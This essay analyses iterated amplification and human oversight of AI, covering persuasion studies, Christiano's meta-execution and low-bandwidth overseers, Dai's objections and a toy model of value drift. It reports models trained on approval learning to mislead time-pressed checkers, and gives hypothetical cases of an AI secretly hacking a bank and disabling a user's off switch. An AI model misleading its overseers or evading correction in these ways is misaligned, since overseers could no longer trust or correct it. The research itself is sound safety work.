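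*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that ordinary training on approval can have this effect. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used rewards that imitated human judgement and did not set out to make the models misleading. People had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after the training than before, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. They also accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24.1 points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs.

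A detection method that works almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted bad behaviour did no better than chance on these models, which is a bad sign for any plan to catch the problem afterwards. However, the checkers were in a hurry and had no AI help, and the models are now very old. H would have more time and better tools, but would also face an AI far better at finding answers that people like.

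Armstrong adds that screening does not remove the pressure. If H rejects copies that seem manipulative, training favours copies that seem trustworthy, which may or may not be honest. He admits that developers could easily patch the cases he describes, but he objects to relying on patches until nobody can think of another hole.

### How far AI can move people's opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes. In a typical condition, the AI increased people's agreement with the assigned position by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination studied would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed.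 Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one of the models remained.

The AI also tended to be less accurate in conditions where it was more persuasive. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of persuasion than its cause.

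Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations, and its human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The people being persuaded were largely unable to notice false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied correlated at only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. AI's advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed. H could impose similar limits on the copies, but would lose some information.

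When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline helps voters much more than it helps amplification, because H's verdict may become training data within minutes of H reading the argument. It also suggests that asking H the same question again months later, without the argument, would be a useful check.

H's job is to approve or reject things, and a test that measured only changes in H's stated views could miss changes in what H approves. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 people and found that AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

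The strongest evidence on the other side comes from everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the two effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

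The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the targeted group never saw it mentioned. That would not protect H, because the reports H reads are about the decision H has to make. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result. Even among people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, and it was no larger for people with more exposure. A brief misleading remark in a long report may therefore have little influence on H, though a sustained case for one answer could have a large influence.

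### Advice on moral questions

Political opinions are only partly about values, so experiments on moral advice are more relevant to value drift. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports experiments using everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. In the first study, 189 people followed AI-written advice to a similar degree whether they believed it came from an AI or a philosopher. In the second, with 490 people, an AI that had just given absurd advice on other problems influenced people as much as one that had given good advice.

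Their third study, with 663 people, tested whether the reasons given for the advice mattered. A recommendation to take the selfish option that gave no reasons, only a neutral retelling of the dilemma, moved people 6.9 points towards it on a 100-point scale. Adding good reasons made no significant difference. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people 6.9 points the other way. People seem to have checked that the advice was not obviously silly and then deferred to it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a moral dilemma. But in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), recommendations without an explanation had less influence than other kinds of pressure, while recommendations with reasoning had about as much influence as social pressure from other people.

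If H defers in this way, asking the copies for reasons will filter out nonsense but not plausible mistakes. H would also supply less of the judgement than the scheme assumes.

A chatbot can change people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then had them discuss some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings the chatbot was not told to change stayed about the same. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

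The title claims rather more than the experiment supports. The participants were few and young, and they changed their ratings of particular acts, which falls short of changing their values. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat them, which could explain the change. Teng and colleagues report that their checks rule this out, but the comparison ratings started near the middle, so they could not show such a drift.

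### How much an overseer resembles these participants

In some respects, H would be harder to mislead than the participants in these experiments, who were mostly paid volunteers with little at stake, talking to a single AI that argued for one side. Developers can choose a careful person, warn them, give them days to decide, and have other copies argue the opposite case. A shift of ten points on a tax policy is also very different from an attack in Christiano's sense. None of these experiments tried to make people abandon a duty they had accepted, and someone who changes their mind about basic income may still be as honest and helpful as before.

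In other respects, H would be easier to mislead. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. H may have no view at all on the new questions of later rounds. In the 2026 debating study, AI's advantage over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue.

The experiments have a deeper limitation as evidence of drift: they measure movement towards a position the researchers assigned. Some participants may have learned something true and would keep their new opinion after more thought, while others may have given in to a stream of claims they could not check. A study of overseers would need to distinguish these groups, for example by later showing people which claims were false and the best opposing case, then counting how many withdrew their verdict. It would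 also have to run over several rounds of training, because Armstrong expects the problem to build up across rounds.

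## Does it help to show each overseer only a small piece?

Christiano proposes security amplification to counter arguments that mislead every copy of H, the human overseer. In this scheme, no copy reads the whole argument. A misleading case for a plan may need several pages to persuade a reader, and someone who sees only one line of it may be safe.

### Splitting a question until every piece is safe

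Suppose we can measure how complex a question is. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack, an input that would turn one person against the group. Let k⁰ be the complexity of questions too simple to split further. Christiano hopes that k⁰ is smaller than kᴬ. If so, the group can keep splitting a question of complexity kᴬ or more until every piece is below kᴬ. Each person then answers a piece too simple to contain an attack, and the group combines the answers in equally small steps.

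An input that would corrupt one person may now not corrupt the group, so the simplest attack on the group should be more complex than kᴬ. Christiano would then build a larger group in which every member is such a group. Each repetition should make the simplest attack more complex, until nobody can find one.

But someone has to make the first split, and anyone who read the whole question to do so would be exposed to it. Christiano proposes avoiding this with meta-execution, in which the system stores everything as short messages that can contain links to other messages. H might see only "Which of A and B is better for C?", where A and B link to two transit plans and C links to a description of the city. H can open a link, send another copy of H a question that contains it, or reply. For example, H can ask what A would cost without opening A, and the copy that receives this question can ask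 others about parts of A.

Christiano gives the example of an imaginary person who fails on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". In meta-execution, one copy of this person would see the word "playing" and another "solitaire". A third would see a message that something lacks a certain property, with links in place of the thing and the property. Together, the copies could work out what the phrase means without any of them seeing it. Copies could also vary their own wording at random, which would make it hard for an attacker to get them to write the phrase.

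Arguments that are more convincing than they should be are harder to deal with. The group would have to judge them through questions like "Does X follow from A and B?", again with links in place of the claims. Christiano thinks this could catch bad steps. But he also considers an argument that convinces H, still seems convincing when H examines how it persuaded him, and passes every further examination of the same kind. Splitting the work would never stop such an argument, though he could not think of a plausible example and was unsure whether it should count as misleading. This is close to the problem of telling drift from learning, which showing each overseer a smaller piece does not solve.

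Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

### When is a piece simpler than the whole?

Christiano measures complexity by how unlikely a question is to come up, because even a short phrase can be very strange. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he would produce question Q if someone asked him to pick a question at random. He imagines all the ways he might do this, apart from actively evil ones, and picks one of those at random too. He might think of an event in his life, or type random characters. Half of the time, he thinks of some other question first and then picks a subquestion that would arise in answering it. The complexity of Q is

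k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. A question with probability 1 in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, and one with probability 1 in 1,000,000 has about 20.

The measure also applies to a whole mix of questions. For each question, we compare how often a procedure asks it with how often µ would produce it, and the complexity of the mix is the logarithm of the largest such ratio. The ratio r that limits how far H's error rate can rise is also the largest such ratio, but with the natural distribution in place of µ. A ratio of 40 is about 5.3 bits.

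Now suppose that the group splits every question into N subquestions, and that a subquestion Q′ can come from any of the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Since half of µ's questions are subquestions of other random questions,

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

A subquestion Q′ is therefore simpler than the original question Q if Q accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that lead to Q′, where N is the number of subquestions. Someone who saw only Q′ would then have at most a 1 in 2N chance of guessing that it came from Q. With 16 subquestions, that chance is at most 1 in 32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion must discard about 5 bits of information about the original.

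Christiano's example of a subquestion is when a certain event happened, which might help answer whether the event was a cause of the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Suppose 64 equally likely questions, each of 40 bits, lead to this subquestion, and each has 16 subquestions. Their total probability is 2⁻³⁴, and dividing by 32 gives 2⁻³⁹, so the subquestion has a complexity below 39 bits. If only four such questions led to it, the formula would guarantee only a complexity below 43 bits, so splitting might have produced a subquestion more complex than the original questions.

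Subquestions about values may be harder to separate from the reason for asking them than subquestions about dates. For example, how much it matters if a street is demolished depends on who lives there and what they would get in return. A subquestion that leaves this out is simpler, but may no longer be the one H needed to answer.

Christiano does not defend the details of this measure. He writes that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use" and expects that people could do better.

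### How little the overseer would see

Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) contains no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of a set of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He is unsure where between these sizes the danger begins.

He bases his confidence in the smaller number partly on how easily people could test it. A person who tries a new question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, gets through about 200,000 a year. At that rate, 10⁸ questions would take one person 500 years, or a thousand people six months. Christiano suspects that testers who looked for weaknesses, instead of drawing questions at random, would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often. Testing 10³⁰ questions would take one person 5 × 10²⁴ years, so no such effort could cover them.

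William Saunders, who later worked on amplification experiments at the research organisation Ought, converted these numbers into amounts of material a person could see at once:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
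| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical text allows more words because each word is partly predictable from those before it.

Saunders calls a person with such narrow limits a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day and may read as much as that time allows. In 15 minutes a person can read perhaps 3,600 words, nearly a hundred times the 38 words that Christiano already considers unsafe. Christiano's optimism was mostly about the low-bandwidth version, but Saunders warned that people tended to picture the high-bandwidth version, find it understandable and plausible, and take that optimism as further support for it.

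A lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer. If only 10⁸ inputs are possible, developers can collect H's answer to each one and store the answers in the table. If H sometimes answers the same input differently, they can record several answers and choose among them at random. The system then behaves as it would with H present. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a system built on a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

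A fixed table could plausibly work, because a small set of simple operations can perform any calculation a computer can if the computer repeats them often enough. People could also put a great deal of thought into the table. Saunders suggested that AI safety researchers could train the overseers beforehand, write a manual on how requests go wrong when split into small questions, and try hard to trick the overseers before using their answers. All of this would happen under normal conditions, without exposure to superhuman arguments. It doesn't establish whether a fixed table would also keep the system's values from drifting.

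But the table changes what amplification is. In Saunders's view, people would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn the result instead of learning to reason by imitating people.

### What people know only when they see the whole

Wei Dai objected that people can use much of their knowledge only when they see a whole problem. A fluent translator has learned from countless complete sentences and cannot state most of that knowledge as rules. Someone who shows the translator two words at a time gets almost none of it. Christiano accepted this and proposed splitting tasks anyway, even though this would sacrifice some abilities. The result would be an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and recommend consulting a dictionary.

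In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai argues that the ability to be helpful could disappear in the same way. Dai describes being helpful as building a picture of the other person, using it to work out what they mean, and balancing the request against their values and their need to stay in control. People do most of this without knowing how. An overseer who worked from fragments would take requests too literally, often without noticing that they were ambiguous. Dai gives the example of asking an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacking into Dai's bank because it does not know that Dai would consider this wrong.

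The system could try to learn about helpfulness from people outside it, much as it could consult a dictionary about French. Dai thinks the same problem would arise with those people. If the system shows them large pieces, it may corrupt them and learn their corrupted idea of helpfulness, but if it shows them only small pieces, it cannot get the knowledge it needs.

Christiano replied that hacking the bank would be a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hacking to avoid correction, or weakened people's normal means of correcting it. He thinks overseers can more plausibly rule out such deliberate acts than every honest mistake. He also expects that a reasonably competent AI would avoid such simple mistakes, and that people could correct an AI that remains corrigible. Dai then added a note to the essay saying that it uses "corrigibility" in a different sense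 from Christiano's.

Christiano also doubted that splitting would destroy as much ability as Dai feared. Dai suggested that he try a 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Under Christiano's method, H would consider each of the 19 places to cut the sentence in two and ask other copies for the likely meanings of each half. Further copies would judge which meanings fit together. The group would interpret each half the same way, down to single words. Doing this in full takes 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, questions about phrases. Only 210 of the phrases are different, so an AI that had already learned to interpret phrases would avoid nearly all the repetition.

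Dai had chosen the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. It can also mean that the children merely tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano was not sure his method would find this reading without searching a very large database of examples. Dai could see the ambiguity without such a search, which counts somewhat in his favour.

Results with images are more encouraging. Christiano played three rounds of a game, inspired by Irving, in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows and the judge may look at only one pixel. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this with a claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on down to the pixel. Christiano believes that an honest debater can win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images from tiny pieces. But three informal rounds are very little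 evidence. A picture also has definite content that each pixel is either consistent with or not, whereas nobody can settle what a person would want by checking one small fact.

Dai also asked how the system would learn from its mistakes. When a customer sends back a bad translation, ordinary machine learning adjusts every part of the model that contributed to the error. But H's answers are fixed, and the mistake may come from a concept that H lacks. Saunders suggested tracing the error back through the tree by asking at each point how the subanswers should have been different. If the AI broke a vase because nobody had told it that vases break, the system could add this fact to its background knowledge. Dai replied that a person debugging a translation program relies on a sense of which results sound wrong, which low-bandwidth overseers would lack. Christiano expected to store the feedback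 and let the system use it in later decisions, but was not sure what this should look like.

Dai wondered why anyone would use people at all if they see so little. They would be "human transistors", carrying out a calculation that programmers could write down directly. Christiano answered that even small pieces give a person much more room for expression than hand-written rules. More importantly, he said, amplification could turn an algorithm that works but is hopelessly slow into something competitive. He gave about a 50% chance that amplification, if it works at all, would use an explicit set of reasoning steps that people understand. Otherwise, it would use a messier set learned from a person.

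The pieces also have to be learnable. Dai gave the example of predicting a property of a molecule. A neural network might learn to do this directly, but someone who splits the problem might produce a subtask that amounts to simulating quantum mechanics, which would be much harder to learn. Christiano agreed that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the original task. If an AI can only find a pattern that happens to work, he would use the pattern and argue separately that it is safe.

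These replies leave the outcome open. Christiano called Dai's essay "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he says amplification's ability to keep working as AI improves seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

### Safe pieces in an unsafe whole

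The wording of H's questions strongly affects whether harmless answers add up to a system that pursues its own guess about the user's wishes. Christiano says that H should ask what to do given that V is the system's best guess about the user's values, and never which behaviour is best according to V. When the question presents V as a guess, it makes sense to check with the user, because V might be wrong. When the question asks only what is best according to V, a check looks like a waste of time and an interruption by the user looks like an obstacle.

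H should take the same care with trivial tasks. If the user wants toast, H should ask for a fast way to make it, along with the advantages and drawbacks of that way, rather than for the fastest way. If a copy working backwards from a goal reaches the step of stopping "this meddlesome human" from interfering, it should recognise that the step is bad.

An overseer can easily recognise a plan to take away the user's off switch when it is stated plainly. But a low-bandwidth overseer might see only "Would doing A make B more likely?", with no sign that A means taking away the switch. The overseer could open more links, but would first need a reason to be suspicious.

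Dai and Saunders, both specialists reading whole paragraphs, misread Christiano's first explanation of this danger, and Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had too. Overseers limited to ten words would depend heavily on training and on the manual, and Christiano said he did not yet know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

### Protection at the cost of judgement

Saunders described the resulting trade-off as one between competence and good intentions. An overseer who sees a lot could be competent in general but might end up deliberately working against the user. One who sees only a small set of inputs could be free of bad intentions but still lack the competence to keep the user in control. He was uncertain whether any point in between would be good enough on both counts.

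The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* argues more broadly that Christiano's replies answer individual objections in ways that seem to make other difficulties worse, and that no single version of the scheme appears to meet them all. For example, limiting each overseer to a smaller piece reduces the danger from attacks but also removes knowledge. Consulting outside experts restores that knowledge but brings back the danger.

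How bad the trade-off is depends largely on how often an AI that means well would make a catastrophic mistake. One participant in the discussion thought such mistakes would be common because people cannot easily pass on their tacit knowledge. Company founders, for example, often struggle to explain to a successor what makes the company work. Christiano thought such subtle mistakes would be rare. He argued that an AI does not need much wisdom to notice that a permanent, binding agreement is a big decision and deserves caution. Dai was less confident, because splitting up the work might work much better for some abilities than for others and leave an AI that is very clever in some areas and foolish in others.

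Moral questions are the hardest test of Christiano's view. "May I delete one of two identical creatures?" has eight words, which fits within the ten-word limit. It would still be complex by Christiano's measure, because hardly anyone would think of asking it, and the group might have to split it further. But a piece such as "Has a deleted copy lost anything?" is no more familiar to H than the original question. Limiting H to small inputs can keep out a long, manipulative argument about the creatures, but it doesn't help H judge what they are worth.

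Christiano mentioned a related case, in which an AI creates suffering minds inside a simulation because it does not realise that this matters. When Dai asked about it, Christiano classed it as a moral error by an AI that is trying to do what its user wants, not a failure of alignment. This use of "alignment" is consistent, but the system's decisions would still express values that H would reject on reflection, which is value drift. Christiano acknowledged that moral progress might slow relative to other progress if amplification cannot automate it. He also granted that even a corrigible set of reasoning steps would leave important questions unsolved, including "Can we avoid value drift over the process of deliberation?"

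### Experiments with finely split tasks

Splitting tasks is now a standard idea in AI oversight, but there have been few empirical tests of such methods, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) points out. The most extreme recent example of splitting involves no human judgement. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. At the time, leading models working alone usually failed with more than five or six disks.

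The researchers gave each move to a separate AI agent, which received only the information it needed for that move. Several agents worked on the same move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For agents that are right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four raises this to about 99%. The system also discarded badly formatted answers because these were often a sign of confused reasoning. It completed the whole puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

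This is good evidence that a long chain of tiny steps can be reliable. But the researchers supplied the steps in advance, whereas H has to discover them. The method also requires that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one, and an attack on H would break that condition. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) similarly requires an indivisible step to have a single correct answer that someone can check objectively. The question of how much a city should pay to preserve a street meets neither requirement.

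Splitting can also hurt when later steps depend on details of earlier ones. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites tests on PlanCraft, a sequential planning task, in which every way of dividing the work among several agents did worse than a single agent, by 39.1% to 70.1%. In its example of fixing a software bug, one agent interprets the failed test, another finds the cause and a third writes the repair, but each receives only a summary of what the previous one learned. Unless one of them contributes new information or abilities, the division just adds work. Dai's worry about translation is similar, although the missing context in these tests was about the task, not anyone's values.

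The closest test with people is Ought (2020), in which experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and made true and false claims about them. The experts supported each claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and other experts added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. The system accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

Judges who saw a claim without an argument did no better than chance. When judges evaluated two-level arguments, the system accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Rejecting every claim would have given 51%. But the researchers chose the best way of combining the judgements after seeing the results, and another reasonable choice gave 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

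Under one setting, Ought's system accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges had overlooked that an important piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation could easily show this. Ought's researchers hoped that larger arguments and better rebuttals would help, but had not yet tested these changes. The judges also saw far more than ten words at a time, so a low-bandwidth overseer would have had even less chance of noticing the missing evidence.

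Another option is to keep the task whole and divide the overseers by expertise. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), experts who cannot identify the right answer provide labels that rule out wrong ones in their own fields. The method is for tasks that do not split easily, and it could preserve some of the context that Ought's judges lacked. But experts who see the whole task can also be exposed to a complete misleading argument, and there may be no expert who can rule out answers to a moral question that nobody has faced.

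## Does keeping the same human in every round hold the values in place?

Showing H only small pieces protects the overseer. Iterated amplification also has a simpler built-in safeguard because it uses the same H in every round. If the AI's values have drifted slightly by round nine, H still has the values of round one and can reject the AI's work in round ten.

### The case for an anchor

Amplification returns to H in every round, unlike repeated photocopying, where each copy is made from the last and the page gradually blurs. The AI of round ten learns from decisions that H makes in round ten, so an earlier AI's error survives only if H accepts it again.

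Each consultation also lasts a day at most, even with a high-bandwidth overseer. In HCH, every copy of H starts from the same state of mind, with no memory of earlier questions. People usually change their convictions over months or years, but a copy of H in round 20 has had at most a day to change.

Christiano expects the AI to help too. In *Corrigibility*, he notes that agents generally prefer to build successors that share their preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of the overseer's preferences will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may be wrong about what these are, but it knows the overseer would want the error reduced. Suppose the AI of round five gives too much weight to commuting time and too little to keeping neighbourhoods intact. If it is corrigible, it will treat these weights as an estimate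 and ask H about hard cases, so the AI of round six should do better.

Christiano calls this a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that successive AIs move towards the same place from any starting point inside the basin. He compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam. A commenter in another discussion gave the example of an AI that follows instructions only when people ask politely, whose owner can politely ask it to become an AI that follows all instructions.

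Whether drift gets corrected depends on why the AI accepts correction. If it has long-term goals almost identical to H's and accepts correction only as a means to those goals, a slight difference between their goals could make it H's adversary. Christiano therefore wants an AI that serves the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it. On this view, a growing team keeps correcting its own drift as long as it stays corrigible.

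He presented this tentatively, labelling the essay "rambling" and the argument "not at all formal". He gave roughly even odds that people could state a clean concept of corrigibility in advance and use it to analyse AI systems. He also granted that some small changes would push a mind out of the basin, and that developers would have to design AIs to make such changes unlikely.

Another critic pointed out that if developers could measure corrigibility and train each AI to have more of it, there would certainly be a basin. But nobody knows how to measure it. The critic who answered the example of the polite AI agreed that most flaws in corrigibility would correct themselves, but thought a system that ran long enough would probably develop one that didn't.

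### A toy model of the pull

A toy model shows what the anchor would have to do. The numbers are invented, and treating values as a single quantity is a large simplification. Let d[n] be the distance between the AI's values in round n and those H would endorse on good reflection. In each round, H's fresh judgement removes a share a of the deviation, and new mistakes add b:

d[n+1] = (1 − a)d[n] + b

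The deviation d stops growing when H removes as much each round as new mistakes add. If H removes a fraction a of the deviation each round and new mistakes add b, this happens when a × d = b, or d = b/a. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.01, the deviation settles at 0.05. Without H's correction, it would keep growing by 0.01 each round.

| Round | No correction | H removes 20% every round | H's share starts at 20% and halves every round |
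|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.049 | 0.196 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.996 |

If H's influence halves every round, the anchor soon makes almost no difference. To hold the deviation at 1, for example, H would have to remove at least 1% of it each round, but H's share falls below 1% after five halvings. H's share eventually becomes too small to hold the deviation at any level, however high, so the deviation grows without limit.

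H's influence might well shrink like this. If each round doubles the size of the group that the AI imitates, H personally does about a thousandth of the thinking by round ten. But H has influence beyond that share, because H still combines the answers at the top and the copies below learned from H's earlier choices. H's power to correct a deviation depends more on whether H can see it than on H's share of the thinking, and it will fall if the deviation lies in details that the reports leave out.

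Corrigible copies could partly make up for the loss of H's influence. If H had no influence but the copies removed 5% of the deviation in each round, the deviation would settle at 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, which is worse than 0.05 but still stable. Christiano's argument amounts to a claim that the copies will keep removing a large enough share of the deviation as they become more capable.

So far the model has assumed that H pulls in the right direction. Suppose instead that H's own judgement is a distance m from what H would endorse on reflection. Then

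d[n+1] = (1 − a)d[n] + a × m + b

and the deviation settles at m + b/a. With m = 0.3 and the earlier numbers, that is 0.35. A stronger pull of a = 0.4 gives 0.325, and even an overseer who redid everything from scratch each round would leave it at 0.31. The anchor prevents endless drift, but holds the AI's values close to H's mistake. In reality m would also vary from round to round, because a person's error rate depends on which questions arrive.

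### Does good behaviour carry over to the next round?

Christiano hoped to argue by induction. If the first AI, A[0], is safe, and a safe A[n] always leads to a safe A[n+1], then every later AI is safe.

Keeping the same human H in every round does not answer Armstrong's point that an AI may be safe only for its current tasks T[n] and powers P[n]. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives the example of an AI that moves boxes and serves people well as long as it cannot look more than 16 moves ahead. A successor that can look 17 moves ahead may find a harmful plan, even though its goal and its overseer are the same. Armstrong adds that even people are not unconditionally aligned with themselves, since in many circumstances others can get them to act against their own interests. We therefore know how H behaves only with the tasks and powers that H has already handled.

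Christiano later told Armstrong that he had a more demanding property in mind. An AI with this property takes no unaligned actions and also judges the next AI in a way that preserves the property, including the next AI's ability to preserve it. Armstrong agreed that such a property would carry over from round to round, but found it much less intuitive than ordinary good behaviour. For any proposed property of this kind, he expected one of four outcomes:

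- The property fails to carry over.
- It already contains a full account of good values, so the induction works but achieves nothing.
- It carries over but is too narrow to make the final AI's goals good.
- It carries over and the result is good, but only one or two rounds were ever needed. Armstrong thought this the least likely.

In the hopeful case, he imagined people using a few rounds of somewhat smarter AI, under tight constraints, to solve specific problems in defining good values. They could then build the final system directly.

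One commenter replied that Armstrong's expectations make sense if the AI in each round maximises some simple measure of value, but early rounds of amplification need not work like that. An AI could aim to help people, detect that it lacks the knowledge to do so, and ask them for guidance. It might go through many rounds before learning a full account of good values, and the induction would keep it safe in the meantime. This is a good reply because asking when unsure is useful long before anyone has a theory of value, though the AI must be able to detect when it is unsure.

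Another commenter imagined a property, power use, that nobody had thought to include. If the first AI uses one watt and each successor uses ten times as much as the last, the increase is harmless for several rounds, but power use reaches 10 gigawatts after ten. H would presumably notice that, but might find it much harder to notice a tenfold increase in how much the AI discounts the interests of future people.

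Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that a chain of small steps could solve a problem that people cannot solve directly. He compared it to voters electing representatives slightly smarter than themselves, who elect slightly smarter ones, and so on up to the top of government. He argued that the extra layers would not obviously remove exploitative politicians. Christiano agreed that any safe way of amplifying people could probably also produce a safe, though very expensive, AI without amplification, which he considered a good reason to expect amplification to be hard.

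### Good members and bad organisations

Even if H stayed the same and every copy meant well, the group could do something that none of them wants. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano wrote, "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." Suppose a company wants more revenue from its video site. One group of copies suggests increasing the number of views, and another, which knows only about that target, meets it by counting every view three times.

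Wei Dai asked why the AI should count as unaligned in such a case if H does not. Dai argued that if H thought for long enough, or worked with enough copies of H, the same misunderstanding could lead H to do the same thing. Christiano replied that a long computation he sets up can be unaligned even though he is aligned. He hoped to show by induction that amplification preserves alignment, but said the argument "isn't trivial" and that he might have to require a stronger property or change the structure of amplification.

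This is a serious limit on the anchor. H's constancy applies to each member of the tree, but the triple counting comes from how the members divide the work. An H who looks at either half of that arrangement in a short consultation will find nothing wrong with it. Longer consultations would give H more chance to notice the triple counting, but also more time for H to change.

Christiano also wanted the amplified team to test each new AI for bad behaviour. Dai objected that the team would have to catch every harmful tendency introduced by distillation, while Christiano promised only that the team would perform well on average. Christiano answered that the team could search many times for an input on which the current AI behaves badly. If 10% of these searches fail, that does not mean the AI misbehaves 10% of the time, and three independent searches would all miss a fault only 0.1% of the time.

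Dai then asked what would happen if the team were good at testing every AI except the one in front of it. Christiano answered that testing the current AI would make up about half of the team's work, so failing at it would badly lower the team's average performance. This is a reasonable plan for finding an AI that plots against its overseers, but it does much less about value drift, because the team can report only behaviour it recognises as bad, and all its searches rely on H's idea of what is bad.

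### Small risks over many rounds

If small errors correct themselves inside the basin, the remaining danger is a sudden jump out of it. A commenter on Armstrong's exchange with Christiano supposed that the desired property has a 99.9% chance of surviving each round. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance that it survives them all is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

Over 20 rounds it would be 98%, so the number of rounds amplification needs matters a lot. The commenter saw a dilemma, because small steps make each new AI easier for the last one to check but also require more rounds. Ten large steps with a 1% risk each would succeed about 90% of the time, much more often than 1,000 small steps with a 0.1% risk each. Dividing a step into 100 smaller ones reduces the total risk only if it cuts the risk per step more than a hundredfold.

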